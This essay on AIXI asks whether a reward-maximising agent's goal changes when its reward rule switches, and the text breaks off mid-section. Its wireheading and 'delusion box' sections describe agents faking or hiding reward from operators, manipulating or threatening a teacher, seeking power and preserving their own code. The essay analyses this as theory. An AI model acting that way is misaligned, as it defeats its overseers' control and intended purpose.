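# Does AIXI have a fixed goal when what it pursues seems to change?

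## How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts to maximize its expected reward. If the people or mechanism providing the reward start rewarding something else, AIXI changes its behavior. Theorists disagree about whether its goal has then changed, partly because they disagree about what counts as a goal for such an agent.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a fuller account and describes the model as combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory finds the best action for an agent that already knows how probable each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, supplies probabilities for an agent that knows nothing beforehand. Hutter writes Solomonoff's weighting as the Greek letter ξ ("xi"), and the agent that plans with it is called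 AIξ, or AIXI.

### Cycles, percepts and histories

The agent interacts with its environment in numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The observation can be as complex as a frame from a video camera, while the reward is a single number. The history is the full record so far, written $a_1 o_1 r_1 a_2 o_2 r_2 \ldots$, where $a$ stands for an action, $o$ for an observation and $r$ for a reward.

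The environment is everything outside the agent, including whoever decides the reward. Hutter deliberately put the reward there because he expected that humans would eventually be the agent's environment, and that they would want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong rather than have it dictate to them.

AIXI receives its reward as a number but has no direct access to the reward rule, which is whatever in the environment determines that number. The rule might be an operator who rewards AIXI for paperclips, or a chess program that sends 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

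Many simpler learning agents work with states that can recur, such as a position on a game board, and assume that a state offers the same prospects each time it recurs. AIXI's state is its complete history, so no state occurs twice. Hutter points out that the model therefore does not assume the environment always behaves the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, also includes environments that change over time among those AIXI covers. So a rule that rewards one thing in cycle 100 and another in cycle 101 is an ordinary case for the theory.

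### The equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the model in one line. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This is easier to take in from the right-hand end.

Each program $q$ is a candidate description of the environment. Its length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024 and a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. This weighting is the universal prior. Solomonoff pictured it as a computer that takes coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular 20-bit program is $2^{-20}$. Short programs get most of the weight, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor, but no program starts with a weight of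 zero.

The sum in front of the weight includes only programs whose output matches the string $o_1r_1..o_mr_m$. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ is the string of observations and rewards that program $q$ would produce if the agent took the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The first $k-1$ entries of $o_1r_1..o_mr_m$ have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong is permanently excluded. The remaining entries are a future that AIXI is considering. The sum is therefore the total weight of the programs that produce this past followed by this future. Dividing it by the total weight of all programs that fit the past would give a proper probability. Hutter omits the division because it scales every option equally and so cannot change which action comes out best.

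Each $q$ is deterministic, but the sum also covers noisy environments because, as Hutter notes, a noisy environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.

The bracket, $r_k + \cdots + r_m$, is the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to cycle $m$, the horizon, which here is also the end of the agent's life. (Hutter also considers agents whose horizon moves forward as they age.) The whole sum matters because the reward for a good move often comes later. In a run of chess games where only a win earns a reward, an agent that considered only the next reward would play very badly. Hutter adds that it would still play badly if it earned small rewards for the pieces on the board. The bracket omits rewards from before cycle $k$ because adding them would raise the total for every option by the same amount and so would not change the choice.

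The rest of the formula alternates between maxima and sums. Each maximum represents a choice by the agent, and each sum averages over the environment's possible responses. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, works through the procedure for a game of two moves, starting from the last one. One possible final move gives a reward of either 0 or 4 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 2. The best final moves in the four situations the agent might have reached have expected rewards of 2, 3, −1 and 3. Adding the rewards of the first move and averaging over the probabilities gives an expected total of 4 for going left at the start, which is higher than the total for going right.

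The order of the sums and maxima matters because it determines what the agent has seen when it chooses each action. Suppose that after its first action an agent sees a red or a green light, with equal probability, and then earns 1 for pressing the button of the same colour. If the sum over lights is outside the maximum over buttons, the agent sees the light before it chooses, and its expected reward is 1. Putting the maximum outside the sum would make the agent choose a button before seeing the light, which would reduce its expected reward to one half.

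The "arg max" at the front picks the first action of the best of these branching plans. AIXI takes that action and receives a real percept, and the history grows by one entry. AIXI then redoes the whole calculation with $k+1$ in place of $k$.

### How AIXI finds out what pays

The equation has no symbol for the reward rule. A program $q$ outputs rewards in the same string as observations, so a reward rule is always part of some program. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as treating all computable dynamics and all computable reward functions as hypotheses, with simpler ones more probable at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the agent to an ideal scientist, since it admits every possible environment at "birth" and narrows the class as data come in.

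For example, consider an AIXI agent with a lifetime of 200 cycles that makes either a paperclip or a staple in each cycle. Its observation shows which one it made. It receives a reward of 1 for each paperclip in cycles 1 to 100 and for each staple in cycles 101 to 200. Otherwise the reward is 0.

An agent that knew the rule from the start would make a hundred paperclips and then a hundred staples, and collect a total reward of 200, while one that only ever made paperclips would collect 100. AIXI has to discover the rule, so it will normally collect somewhat less than 200. Nobody can compute its exact course, but plausibly it discovers early that making paperclips brings reward and keeps making them. By the end of cycle 100, its history fits a great many programs, some of which differ only in what they output next.

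| Reward rule inside the program | Fits cycles 1–100? | Predicted reward for a paperclip in cycle 101 | Still fits if that reward is 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips always pay | Yes | 1 | No |
| Paperclips pay up to cycle 150, then staples | Yes | 1 | No |
| Paperclips pay up to cycle 100, then staples | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Paperclips pay up to cycle 100, then nothing does | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Staples always pay | No | – | – |

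The first program has no need to spell out a date or a second product, so it will be shorter than the third. If the difference is 20 bits, the true rule has about a millionth of the weight of the false one, and AIXI makes a paperclip in cycle 101. It gets nothing. Both programs that predicted a 1 are now out. Of the two that remain in the table, the one on which nothing pays any more has no influence on the next choice, since on that hypothesis all actions are equally useless. The other favours staples. (Other programs survive as well, for instance one in which cycle 101 was a single missed payment, and they favour paperclips. It may take a few more zeros to get rid of them.)

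AIXI can learn about the change without losing any reward. If its observations include a notice of the coming change, and earlier notices from the same source came true, the programs that include the change may dominate its predictions well before cycle 101. AIXI then switches to staples on time.

There is a theorem behind the hope that AIXI catches on. For plain prediction of a binary sequence, without actions, Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors of the universal prior, added up over all time, stay below

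$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

plus a constant. Here $\mu$ is the true source of the data and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for it, so the limit rises by about 0.35 for each extra bit. Hutter carries the finiteness of the total over to the case with actions. The theorem does not promise a correct prediction in cycle 101. It caps the total error, and a rule with a switch in it has a higher cap than a rule without one. Hutter also warns that accurate prediction does not by itself guarantee good behaviour. There is some dependence on the choice of universal machine too, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Hutter treats this as slight, while Genewein and colleagues think it may matter in practice.

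This definition of an agent doesn't provide a way to build one. Hutter classes AIXI's actions as limit-computable, meaning a procedure can eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody running it could tell when it had. Hutter's cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to length $l$ and time $t$ and needs computation of the order $t\cdot 2^l$. A more practical approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a miniature form of poker without knowing the rules.

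AIXI is also separate from its environment. In Hutter's set-up, the agent and the environment each have a private working memory, and only actions and percepts pass between them. Genewein and colleagues add that because AIXI is uncomputable, it is not among the computable environments it considers, so it cannot think of itself as part of the world. A real machine would need to, since it could drop an anvil on its own processor. Because AIXI is separate, nothing at the bench can alter its equation, and any change in cycle 101 is on the environment's side.

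### What "goal" may refer to

Hutter uses "goal" in different senses within a single article. He writes that the biological goal of animals and humans is to survive and spread, that the goal of AI systems should be usefulness to humans, and, a few pages later, that the goal of the agent should be to maximise received rewards. Survival and usefulness depend on the state of the world, whereas received reward is a number in the agent's input.

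In the narrowest sense, an agent's goal is the quantity it maximises. For AIXI, this is expected total reward by definition.

A goal may also be a ranking of whole histories. A utility function provides such a ranking by assigning a number to each history, and AIXI's own is simply the sum of the rewards:

$$u(a_1o_1r_1..a_mo_mr_m) = r_1 + \cdots + r_m$$

Other utility functions could replace AIXI's reward. *Universal agents and utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a function that assigns a value to every possible future history. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work out the mathematics for a wide class of utility functions, partly because standard AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal and they want users to be able to specify the utility function.

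At the bench, one alternative to AIXI's function $u$ would be a function $v$ that counts the paperclips the agent observes in cycles 1 to 100 and the staples it observes in cycles 101 to 200. For every history that the bench can produce, $u$ and $v$ give the same number. They would differ only if the rewards stopped matching the products, for example if the operator started sending a 1 for nothing. But an agent that maximised $v$ would switch to staples in cycle 101 without having to learn this from the rewards, because the date is written into $v$. AIXI has to learn from its history both when to switch and that staples are what to make, since $u$ includes neither.

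In the third sense, a goal is a state of the world that the agent aims at. Someone who wants there to be paperclips does not get what they want from a convincing picture of paperclips. Neither $u$ nor $v$ captures this, because both depend only on what reaches the agent. If the camera shows a paperclip when the tray is empty, $v$ still goes up. *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, a reply to the LessWrong post, objects that the proposed function still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what actually happens outside the agent.

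The "reward hypothesis" can't by itself settle whether these senses are distinct for AIXI. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received signal. If he is right, any ranking or aim can be recast as a reward, so some would deny that the senses are distinct. Wyeth and Hutter cite work on when a preference ordering can be represented this way, but observe that such results typically assume that the future depends only on a present state, which AIXI does not assume.

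People also attribute goals to something based on its behavior, to predict what it will do. A worker who packs the items from the bench may say that the machine wants paperclips, which predicts its behavior correctly for a hundred cycles and then fails badly. The worker might then say that the machine now wants staples, that it wanted paperclips until cycle 101 and staples afterwards, or that it only ever wanted reward. The last two descriptions fit the record equally well, apart from occasional mistakes while AIXI was learning, but they lead to different predictions if the operator changes the rule again in cycle 150.

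Given a choice between making a paperclip and making a staple, AIXI makes a paperclip in cycle 60 and a staple in cycle 160. The same equation produces both choices. One could conclude that AIXI's goal changed between the two cycles, or that it had a single goal throughout, either reward or a time-indexed goal of making paperclips before cycle 101 and staples from then on. One could also conclude that paperclips and staples were never its goal.

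## The view that reward is AIXI's only goal

On this view, AIXI's goal does not change in cycle 101. It pursues reward both before and after the switch, and paperclips were only a way of getting it. Someone who says the machine "wants paperclips" is briefly describing what currently brings it reward.

The main evidence is the equation, in which only the total reward ranks one future above another. Paperclips come in only as part of a hypothesis about what pays. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, make the point formally. They define a general agent with a blank where the utility function goes, and then fill in the blank in different ways. For an agent that learns from reward, they write

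$$u(h) = r_{|h|}$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $|h|$ is its length. The utility of a history is just the latest reward in it, and the agent adds up these utilities over the cycles it plans for. AIXI is the version that makes its predictions with the universal prior.

The same thing is visible in the code of *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser program that runs small approximations of AIXI and related agents. Every agent has a utility function, which for the reward-based agents only reads the reward out of the percept. Changing that one line of code produces an agent that seeks information instead of reward.

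In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), Anja Heinisch suggests picturing AIXI's computation as an attempt to maximise the height of some bars on a screen, which the agent can't connect to any pattern in the environment. Taken literally, the last part is too strong, because AIXI learns in great detail what makes the bars go up. But it doesn't treat the bars as a sign of something else that it wants. If someone raises them by pushing a button, AIXI may do what that person would like, or it may threaten them, deceive them or get somebody else to push the button. Hutter also expects a reward maximiser to manipulate or threaten its teacher. Wyeth and Hutter go further and suggest that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose. If that is right, AIXI would still seek power if the operator rewarded it for staples instead of paperclips,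 which is easier to explain if reward was the goal all along.

### A change of belief

A change of belief is enough to explain the switch at the bench, even though it looks like a change of goal. For simplicity, suppose that AIXI considers only two hypotheses, both of them programs. "Always" rewards paperclips in every cycle. "Switch" is 10 bits longer, and rewards paperclips up to cycle 100 and staples from then on.

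If Always has a length of $\ell$ bits, the prior odds in its favour are

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{2^{-(\ell+10)}} = 2^{10} = 1024.$$

Over the next hundred cycles, AIXI makes a hundred paperclips and receives a hundred rewards. Both programs predicted every reward, so the odds between Always and the other program do not change.

| Start of cycle | Odds, Always to Switch | Expected reward for a paperclip | Expected reward for a staple |
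|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1024 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 1024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 102 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

In cycle 101, AIXI gives Always a probability of 1024/1025 and makes another paperclip, the product more likely to earn a reward in that cycle. Looking further ahead would not change its choice, because either product would reveal which hypothesis is true, and AIXI could then collect a reward in each of the 99 remaining cycles.

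The paperclip earns no reward. The hypothesis Always predicted a reward of 1, so it is ruled out, and Switch now has all the weight, even though it started with a thousand times less. AIXI makes staples for the rest of its lifetime and ends with a total reward of 199, one less than if it had known the rule.

The last two rows of the table differ only in probabilities and what follows from them. AIXI still ranks futures by the reward they contain, but its beliefs about which futures contain reward have changed. Similarly, a commuter who starts taking the bus because the railway line has closed still wants to get to work.

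### Faking the reward

For the first hundred cycles, though, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have behaved the same way. An observer can tell the two agents apart only if the reward stops depending on paperclips.

Suppose the paperclip press jams one time in ten, so each attempt to make a paperclip earns an average reward of 0.9. AIXI then learns that holding two wires together will give it a reward of 1 in every cycle without making anything. Over the next 50 cycles, it can expect either 45 paperclips and a reward of 45, or no paperclips and a reward of 50. An agent that wanted paperclips would leave the wires alone, but AIXI would hold them together because the equation maximizes only expected reward.

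This is usually called wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes it as a general incentive for agents that learn from reward, because they gain by taking a shortcut to the reward sensor. Hutter had been less sure in 2012. Asked whether AIXI would hack its reward system, he answered "likely no", because the agent would probably die and so lose its long-term reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for more. He assumed the answer depended on whether hacking would increase the agent's long-term reward, so even his "likely no" supports the view that reward is the goal.

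Ring and Orseau study the question with an imaginary device they call the delusion box. They divide the agent's environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and the box, which sits between that world and the agent. In each cycle, the inner environment produces an observation, which includes a reward if the agent is reward-based. The box then applies a function $d$ to the observation and passes the result to the agent.

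The agent chooses $d$. Each of its actions consists of an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged. The inner environment can't read the program, so an operator there could not notice the tampering and punish it. The agent doesn't initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box's existence as probable as their argument requires. AIXI's equation stays the same because the box and the inner environment together are another environment.

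The reward-based agent can program the box to output a reward of 1, the maximum, in every cycle. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box being real, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects to earn honestly if the box is real. Using the box is then worth at least $P$ per cycle. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum whenever there is no box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

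$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With the jamming press, $\bar r$ is 0.9 and the threshold is about 91%. If honest work gave an average reward of 0.5, the agent would need to be only 67% sure. These figures are cautious because the calculation assumes the worst outcome if the agent tries to program a box that doesn't exist.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others that differ from it only in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

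| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Rewards received | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a set goal, judged from its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes, to make its inputs easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Not consistently, since the box has little to teach it |

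The goal-seeking agent can succeed only once, and each cycle of delay halves the value of success. If actually reaching the goal takes 10 cycles and faking the right observations takes 3, the box is the better choice when the agent thinks it more than 1/128 likely to be real. The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to avoid errors. It would make many errors while learning the pattern of a complicated world, and it can avoid them by replacing its observations with a simple repeating sequence.

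The knowledge-seeking agent maximises $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the environments that still fit its history $h$. This value rises when an observation rules some of them out. If the agent programs a box itself, the box's outputs can't distinguish between the many environments that contain such a box, so the agent eventually has to look at the inner environment to learn more.

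Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and they reserve the word "proof" for stricter reasoning. The argument about the reward-based agent is short and hard to fault if we grant that the agent can find the box. The favourable result for the knowledge-seeking agent needs more care. In *AIXIjs*, two close relatives of that agent stopped exploring when they found a tile that emitted random percepts, and stayed to watch it. The tile was an ordinary part of their environment, but it served them about as well as a delusion box would have. A third version, which valued only changes in its own beliefs, ignored the noise.

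The utility function in each agent's definition predicts whether it will use the box, which is what matters most for AIXI. The agent's earlier work in the inner environment is a poor guide, because a reward-based agent and an agent that really wanted paperclips might have identical records up to the day they find the box. The goal-seeking agent uses the box too, so the box does not show that reward is especially easy to corrupt. In one respect the goal-seeking agent is worse off, because it has to replace what it sees, while the reward-based agent can overwrite the reward and keep the rest of its observations. Ring and Orseau therefore compare the reward-based agent to a drug user who can still think clearly and see what is going on.

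Whether the agent fails by using the box depends on whose goal we judge it by. Ring and Orseau call the behavior undesirable because the agent no longer maximises utility in the true, inner environment. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) replies that the agent may not find the true environment rewarding, and that reward hacking looks bad only when we judge it by some other goal. That seems right for AIXI, since using the box achieves what its equation ranks highest, even though it fails the operator, who wanted paperclips.

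### Goals as descriptions

The view still owes an account of the worker who says that the machine wants paperclips, since he is not talking nonsense.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers such an account in *True Believers* (1981), which develops an idea from his *Intentional Systems* (1971). He describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, one works from its material and the laws of physics. With the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. With the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People usually predict a chess computer's moves this way. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is simply being a system whose behavior one can reliably predict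 with the intentional stance.

Dennett says that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Goals are therefore not a matter of taste. Dennett also considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is. The prediction that it won't move comes true, but we knew that already, so the talk of desires adds nothing. The worker's description, "It wants paperclips", is more useful because it gives people a practical way to predict what AIXI will do. Predicting from AIXI's equation, which is its design, would be the design stance, but nobody can compute the equation.

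Dennett also has a rule that fits the bench well. We should attribute to a system a desire for whatever it believes to be the best means to its other ends. By this rule AIXI does want paperclips in cycle 60, in the sense in which someone who wants to cook dinner wants a saucepan. If we ask why it wants them, the answer is that they bring reward. If we then ask why it wants reward, there is nothing more to say, and for Dennett this is the mark of the most basic desires. (His own examples are things like comfort and the absence of pain.)

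Dennett's discussion of the thermostat supports the same conclusion. A simple thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping a room warm, but the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its apparent goal depends on what it is connected to. Dennett thinks that a system can be reconnected in fewer ways as it gains more ways to perceive and act, because a complex system would notice the change and would no longer fit just any setting. AIXI is unusual because it can notice almost anything about its surroundings, yet an operator can still redirect it from paperclips to staples about as easily as an engineer can move a thermostat from a boiler to a tank.

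### Is "it seeks reward" a description too?

If "it wants paperclips" is only a description that helps us predict AIXI, then on Dennett's account so is "it seeks reward." The reward description is the better of the two, since it still holds after the switch in cycle 101, and it would hold after another switch in cycle 150 or after AIXI discovered the wires. But that does not make it the only true description, because Dennett says explicitly that one pattern in a system's behavior does not rule out another. Someone who relies on the intentional stance alone can conclude that reward is AIXI's most dependable goal, but not that it is the only one.

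Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code is stored in the environment, where something could overwrite it. In a simplified case with a delusion box available, they argue that the best possible reward-based agent acts exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its original code, because it needs that code intact to keep getting reward from the box. An observer could not tell from behavior in that setting whether the agent is after reward or survival.

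A defender of the view can reply that AIXI's definition mentions reward but not paperclips or survival. Replacing the reward sum $r_k+\cdots+r_m$ with a count of intact copies of the agent's code would define a different agent, whereas changing what the operator rewards would put the same agent in a different environment. This gives reward a status that the other descriptions of AIXI's goal lack. The argument is also safer than one from behavior, because any behavior maximises some utility function.

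For AIXI as a piece of mathematics, the reply succeeds. It fixes the quantity that AIXI maximises, and no observer's choice of words comes into it. (Someone could still deny that the quantity an agent maximises should count as its goal, but that is a different complaint.)

The reply applies less fully to a physical machine. Reward in the equation is the symbol $r$, but a machine may have a button, a signal in a wire, a number in memory and a copy of that number in the program's planner. Normally these all agree. If the agent tampers with one of them, they no longer agree, and the equation doesn't specify which is the reward. The builder has to decide that, and the machine may have competing hypotheses about where its reward comes from.

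A real machine also maximises imperfectly. In one experiment in *AIXIjs*, agents explore a small maze with a single dispenser that gives reward at random, which also makes it the only source of noise. Two agents that seek unpredictable percepts collected more reward on average than the agent trying to maximise reward, although all of them had the same prior beliefs, planning depth and amount of computation. The thesis does not explain this result. An observer who judged only by results would have picked the wrong agent as the reward seeker, and would have needed to read the code to find the mistake.

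One line of the *AIXIjs* code settles the question. The reply therefore applies to any machine that, like AIXI, uses predicted reward to choose its actions. It does not apply to a machine that was trained with rewards but doesn't use predicted reward when it acts. Saying that such a machine "seeks reward" would be a guess about its behavior, just as saying that it "wants paperclips" would be.

A commenter on Heinisch's post makes a much stronger claim. He says that any machine we actually build will choose its behavior by computing some internal measure, so its goal will always be to maximise that measure, whether we call it a reward or a utility. But a machine can use a number to choose between plans without ranking them by how large that number will later become. For example, it might compute how many paperclips each plan would produce and pick the plan with the highest number. A plan to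 write a huge number into its own memory would produce no paperclips, so it would score zero. AIXI does rank plans by a number that it will later receive, but that is because of how AIXI is defined, and other machines need not do the same.

### Obeying orders

Another objection is that this kind of constancy is too easy to achieve. "Pursue whatever is rewarded" stays the same when the operator switches from rewarding paperclips to rewarding staples, but only in the way that "obey orders" stays the same when an officer tells a soldier to dig a trench and then to fill it in. A general enough description of a goal can hide any change of purpose. A man who leaves medicine for the priesthood and later leaves the priesthood for gambling has always done whatever he wanted at the time, but it would be silly to conclude that his goal never changed.

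The objection is right about the gambler, because "whatever he wants at the time" fits every possible life and so gives no information about his. But "obey orders" and "maximise reward" both rule out some behaviour. For example, AIXI will not make a staple in cycle 60 or a paperclip in cycle 160 unless it is mistaken about which one is rewarded or expects to learn something by doing so.

There is a real difference between wanting whatever fits a description and wanting a particular thing. Suppose that a lobbyist and an old friend are both trying to arrange dinner with Anna, who is the mayor. The lobbyist wants dinner with the mayor, whoever that may be, while the friend wants dinner with Anna. Until the election they behave alike. If Anna loses, the lobbyist invites her successor and the friend invites Anna again. The lobbyist now pursues a different person, but her desire is the one she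 started with. (Philosophers call her desire *de dicto*, meaning that it is about whatever fits the words, and the friend's *de re*, meaning that it is about the thing itself.)

The two desires lead to different behavior even before the election. The lobbyist has a reason to follow the polls and to get to know the other candidate. Similarly, AIXI has a reason to look for notice of the coming change and act on it, without trying to keep paperclips rewarded for their own sake. An agent that wanted paperclips themselves would treat the same notice as bad news about its rewards and carry on making paperclips. So the claim that AIXI's goal stays the same through the switch is substantive, because we can use it to predict what AIXI will do when paperclips stop bringing reward.

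The comparison with the soldier fails in one respect. AIXI gains by faking a reward, but a soldier who really wants to obey his commander gains nothing by forging an order and carrying it out, because his desire is about another person. So "do whatever the operator rewards" is also the wrong description of AIXI's goal. Once AIXI finds the wires that let it fake rewards, the operator matters to it no more than the paperclips do, unless the operator could take the wires away.

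## The view that a goal which flips at a set time is not fixed

Reward is one candidate for a goal that AIXI keeps through all 200 cycles at the bench. The other is the time-indexed goal of making paperclips up to cycle 100 and staples from then on. Calling the second a single fixed goal can seem like cheating, because it looks like two goals, one followed by the other.

On this view, calling a goal fixed should rule something out. An agent that makes only paperclips for a hundred cycles and only staples for the next hundred is about as plain a case of a changed goal as we could observe. If we can still call its goal fixed by writing "until cycle 100" into it, we can do the same for an agent that moves on to thumbtacks in cycle 130, or one that changes product whenever it rains. A goal described this way would rule out as little as the gambler's "whatever he wants at the time".

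The time-indexed goal also doesn't explain the switch. If AIXI's goal is reward, it switches to staples because making them has started to bring reward. "Paperclips until cycle 100, then staples" only records that the switch happens. Wanting paperclips gives no reason to want staples later, and neither desire explains why the switch comes in cycle 101 rather than cycle 91.

A similar argument appears in *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a LessWrong thread that is not about AIXI. The thread describes a superintelligent agent that makes cups and knows its goal will change to making paperclips on New Year's Eve. One commenter objects that such a utility function is discontinuous in time and probably breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for consistent preferences between gambles. He suggests that the agent might see itself as two agents, one of which ends with the year. Another commenter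 sees a "single unchanging goal" of cups until 2025 and paperclips after that.

The point about von Neumann and Morgenstern is wrong if the agent has one ranking that covers both periods. Suppose it scores each history by the number of cups made before the date plus the number of paperclips made after it. Every history gets a number, so the agent's preferences can't be circular, and it can compare gambles by their average scores. One of the conditions is called continuity, but it concerns small changes in probability, not time. The first commenter more or less accepts this. He is really objecting to an agent that wants only cups now and will want only paperclips later.

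### A utility function for any behavior

A short proof supports the suspicion that "fixed goal" is an empty phrase. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history it might face. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to a history if every action in it matches the policy, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always scores 1, the maximum, so it maximises a utility function that never changes.

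The proof applies to an agent that switches to staples in cycle 101, and to one that chooses what to make from a list of past coin flips. If every such function counts as a fixed goal, no behavior could show that a goal had changed.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses a version of this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was answering an argument based on coherence theorems, which show that if an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's own and sometimes does better. The argument is that a highly capable agent would avoid such mistakes, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser, which many people consider dangerous.

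Shah replies that everything looks like an expected utility maximiser. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise some utility function and nobody could exploit either, but it would be odd to say that the twitching robot had a goal. He concludes that we can't infer that an agent has goals just because it maximises some utility function.

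His question is whether an agent has goals at all, but the same point applies to whether its goals stay the same. If even a twitching robot has an unchanging utility function, then finding one for AIXI at the bench is no evidence that AIXI kept its goal.

The proof is limited, though, because we need to know the policy before we can write down the function. If someone waits until cycle 200 and then fits a goal to the record, the goal is empty because it was chosen to match whatever the agent did. But suppose someone says in cycle 50 that the agent wants paperclips until cycle 100 and staples afterwards. A run of paperclips from cycle 130 would count heavily against that claim, so a time-indexed goal does rule things out when it is stated in advance.

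A critic of the flipping goal could say that only utility functions over snapshots of the world at a particular time count as goals, not functions over whole histories. A function over snapshots can't favour paperclips in cycle 60 and staples in cycle 160 unless the snapshot includes a clock, so the flipping agent would not have a single fixed goal. This restriction would give "fixed" a clear meaning, and Shah notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem becomes more interesting when the outcomes are snapshots. But the restriction excludes too much, because someone may want to keep a promise, and a snapshot of the world doesn't show who promised what. Shah also says that functions over snapshots can't capture everything we are interested in.

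Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah's conclusion. By goal-directed behavior she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and she thinks the coherence arguments imply a force that pushes agents toward it. Even if she is right, that force would not remove a date from an agent's goal, because an agent with a single ranking of histories that includes the date is already coherent.

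Another reply, from a commenter on Shah's post, is that nobody could build most of these odd agents, because an effectively random policy needs a lookup table larger than the physical universe. The arithmetic supports this claim. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, a patternless policy needs one bit for every sequence of percepts the agent might have received. That is 1,023 bits for 10 cycles, more than a million for 20, and a 61-digit number for the 200 cycles at the bench. Shah broadly agreed, but pointed out that one could still build the twitching robot.

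### What a date costs

This exchange suggests that real goals might be the simple ones. Shah similarly expects most agents that contain an explicit utility function to be goal-directed, because a written-out function must be fairly simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behavior.

The flip passes this test easily. Ten bits can distinguish $2^{10} = 1024$ numbers, so specifying an arbitrary cycle near 1000 takes roughly 10 bits. A program also has to mark where the number ends. One standard method, the Elias delta code, uses 16 bits in total for any number from 512 to 1023. The function needs a few more bits for the "if", and it has to describe staples as well as paperclips.

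A round number may take fewer bits to specify, because a program can compute it instead of storing its digits. For 1000, which is ten cubed, this saves a few bits at most. For very large dates it can save many more. Writing $10^{100}$ in binary takes 333 bits, but a short program can produce it.

With only 200 cycles, specifying the date takes even less information. The table shows approximately how much information it takes to specify the schedule to someone who already knows the two products and the number of switches.

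| Schedule over 200 cycles | Approximate cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Paperclips throughout | 0 |
| One switch, at any cycle | 8 |
| Five switches, at any cycles | 31 |
| A separate choice in every cycle | 200 |

Stating the goal gradually takes more effort, and there is no obvious point at which a schedule stops being one goal. By the last row, though, the "goal" is just a list of what to make in each cycle, and stating it is no easier than describing the behavior.

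A test based on simplicity alone also counts too many things as having goals. "Score 1 for each twitch" is a very short utility function, so by this test the twitching robot has a goal. A better test would compare the utility function with the policy it is supposed to explain. The robot's policy is already as short as "twitch", so attributing a goal to the robot is as pointless as attributing one to Dennett's lectern. An agent that keeps producing paperclips through power cuts, jammed presses and shortages of wire has a complicated policy, and "make paperclips" summarises much of it. "Paperclips until cycle 100, then staples" summarises the flipping agent's policy nearly as well.

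That is a good reason to take the time-indexed description seriously, but it doesn't answer the original complaint. We can use the same information to describe the agent as having a single goal with a date in it, or as having one goal until the date and a different goal afterwards. Both descriptions have to mention paperclips, staples and cycle 100, so they are about equally long, and we can't determine which is right by counting bits.

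### Grue cups and universal machines

Counting bits also requires choosing a language to count them in. In *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, the commenter who defended the single unchanging goal compared it to an order for "grue" cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue afterward.

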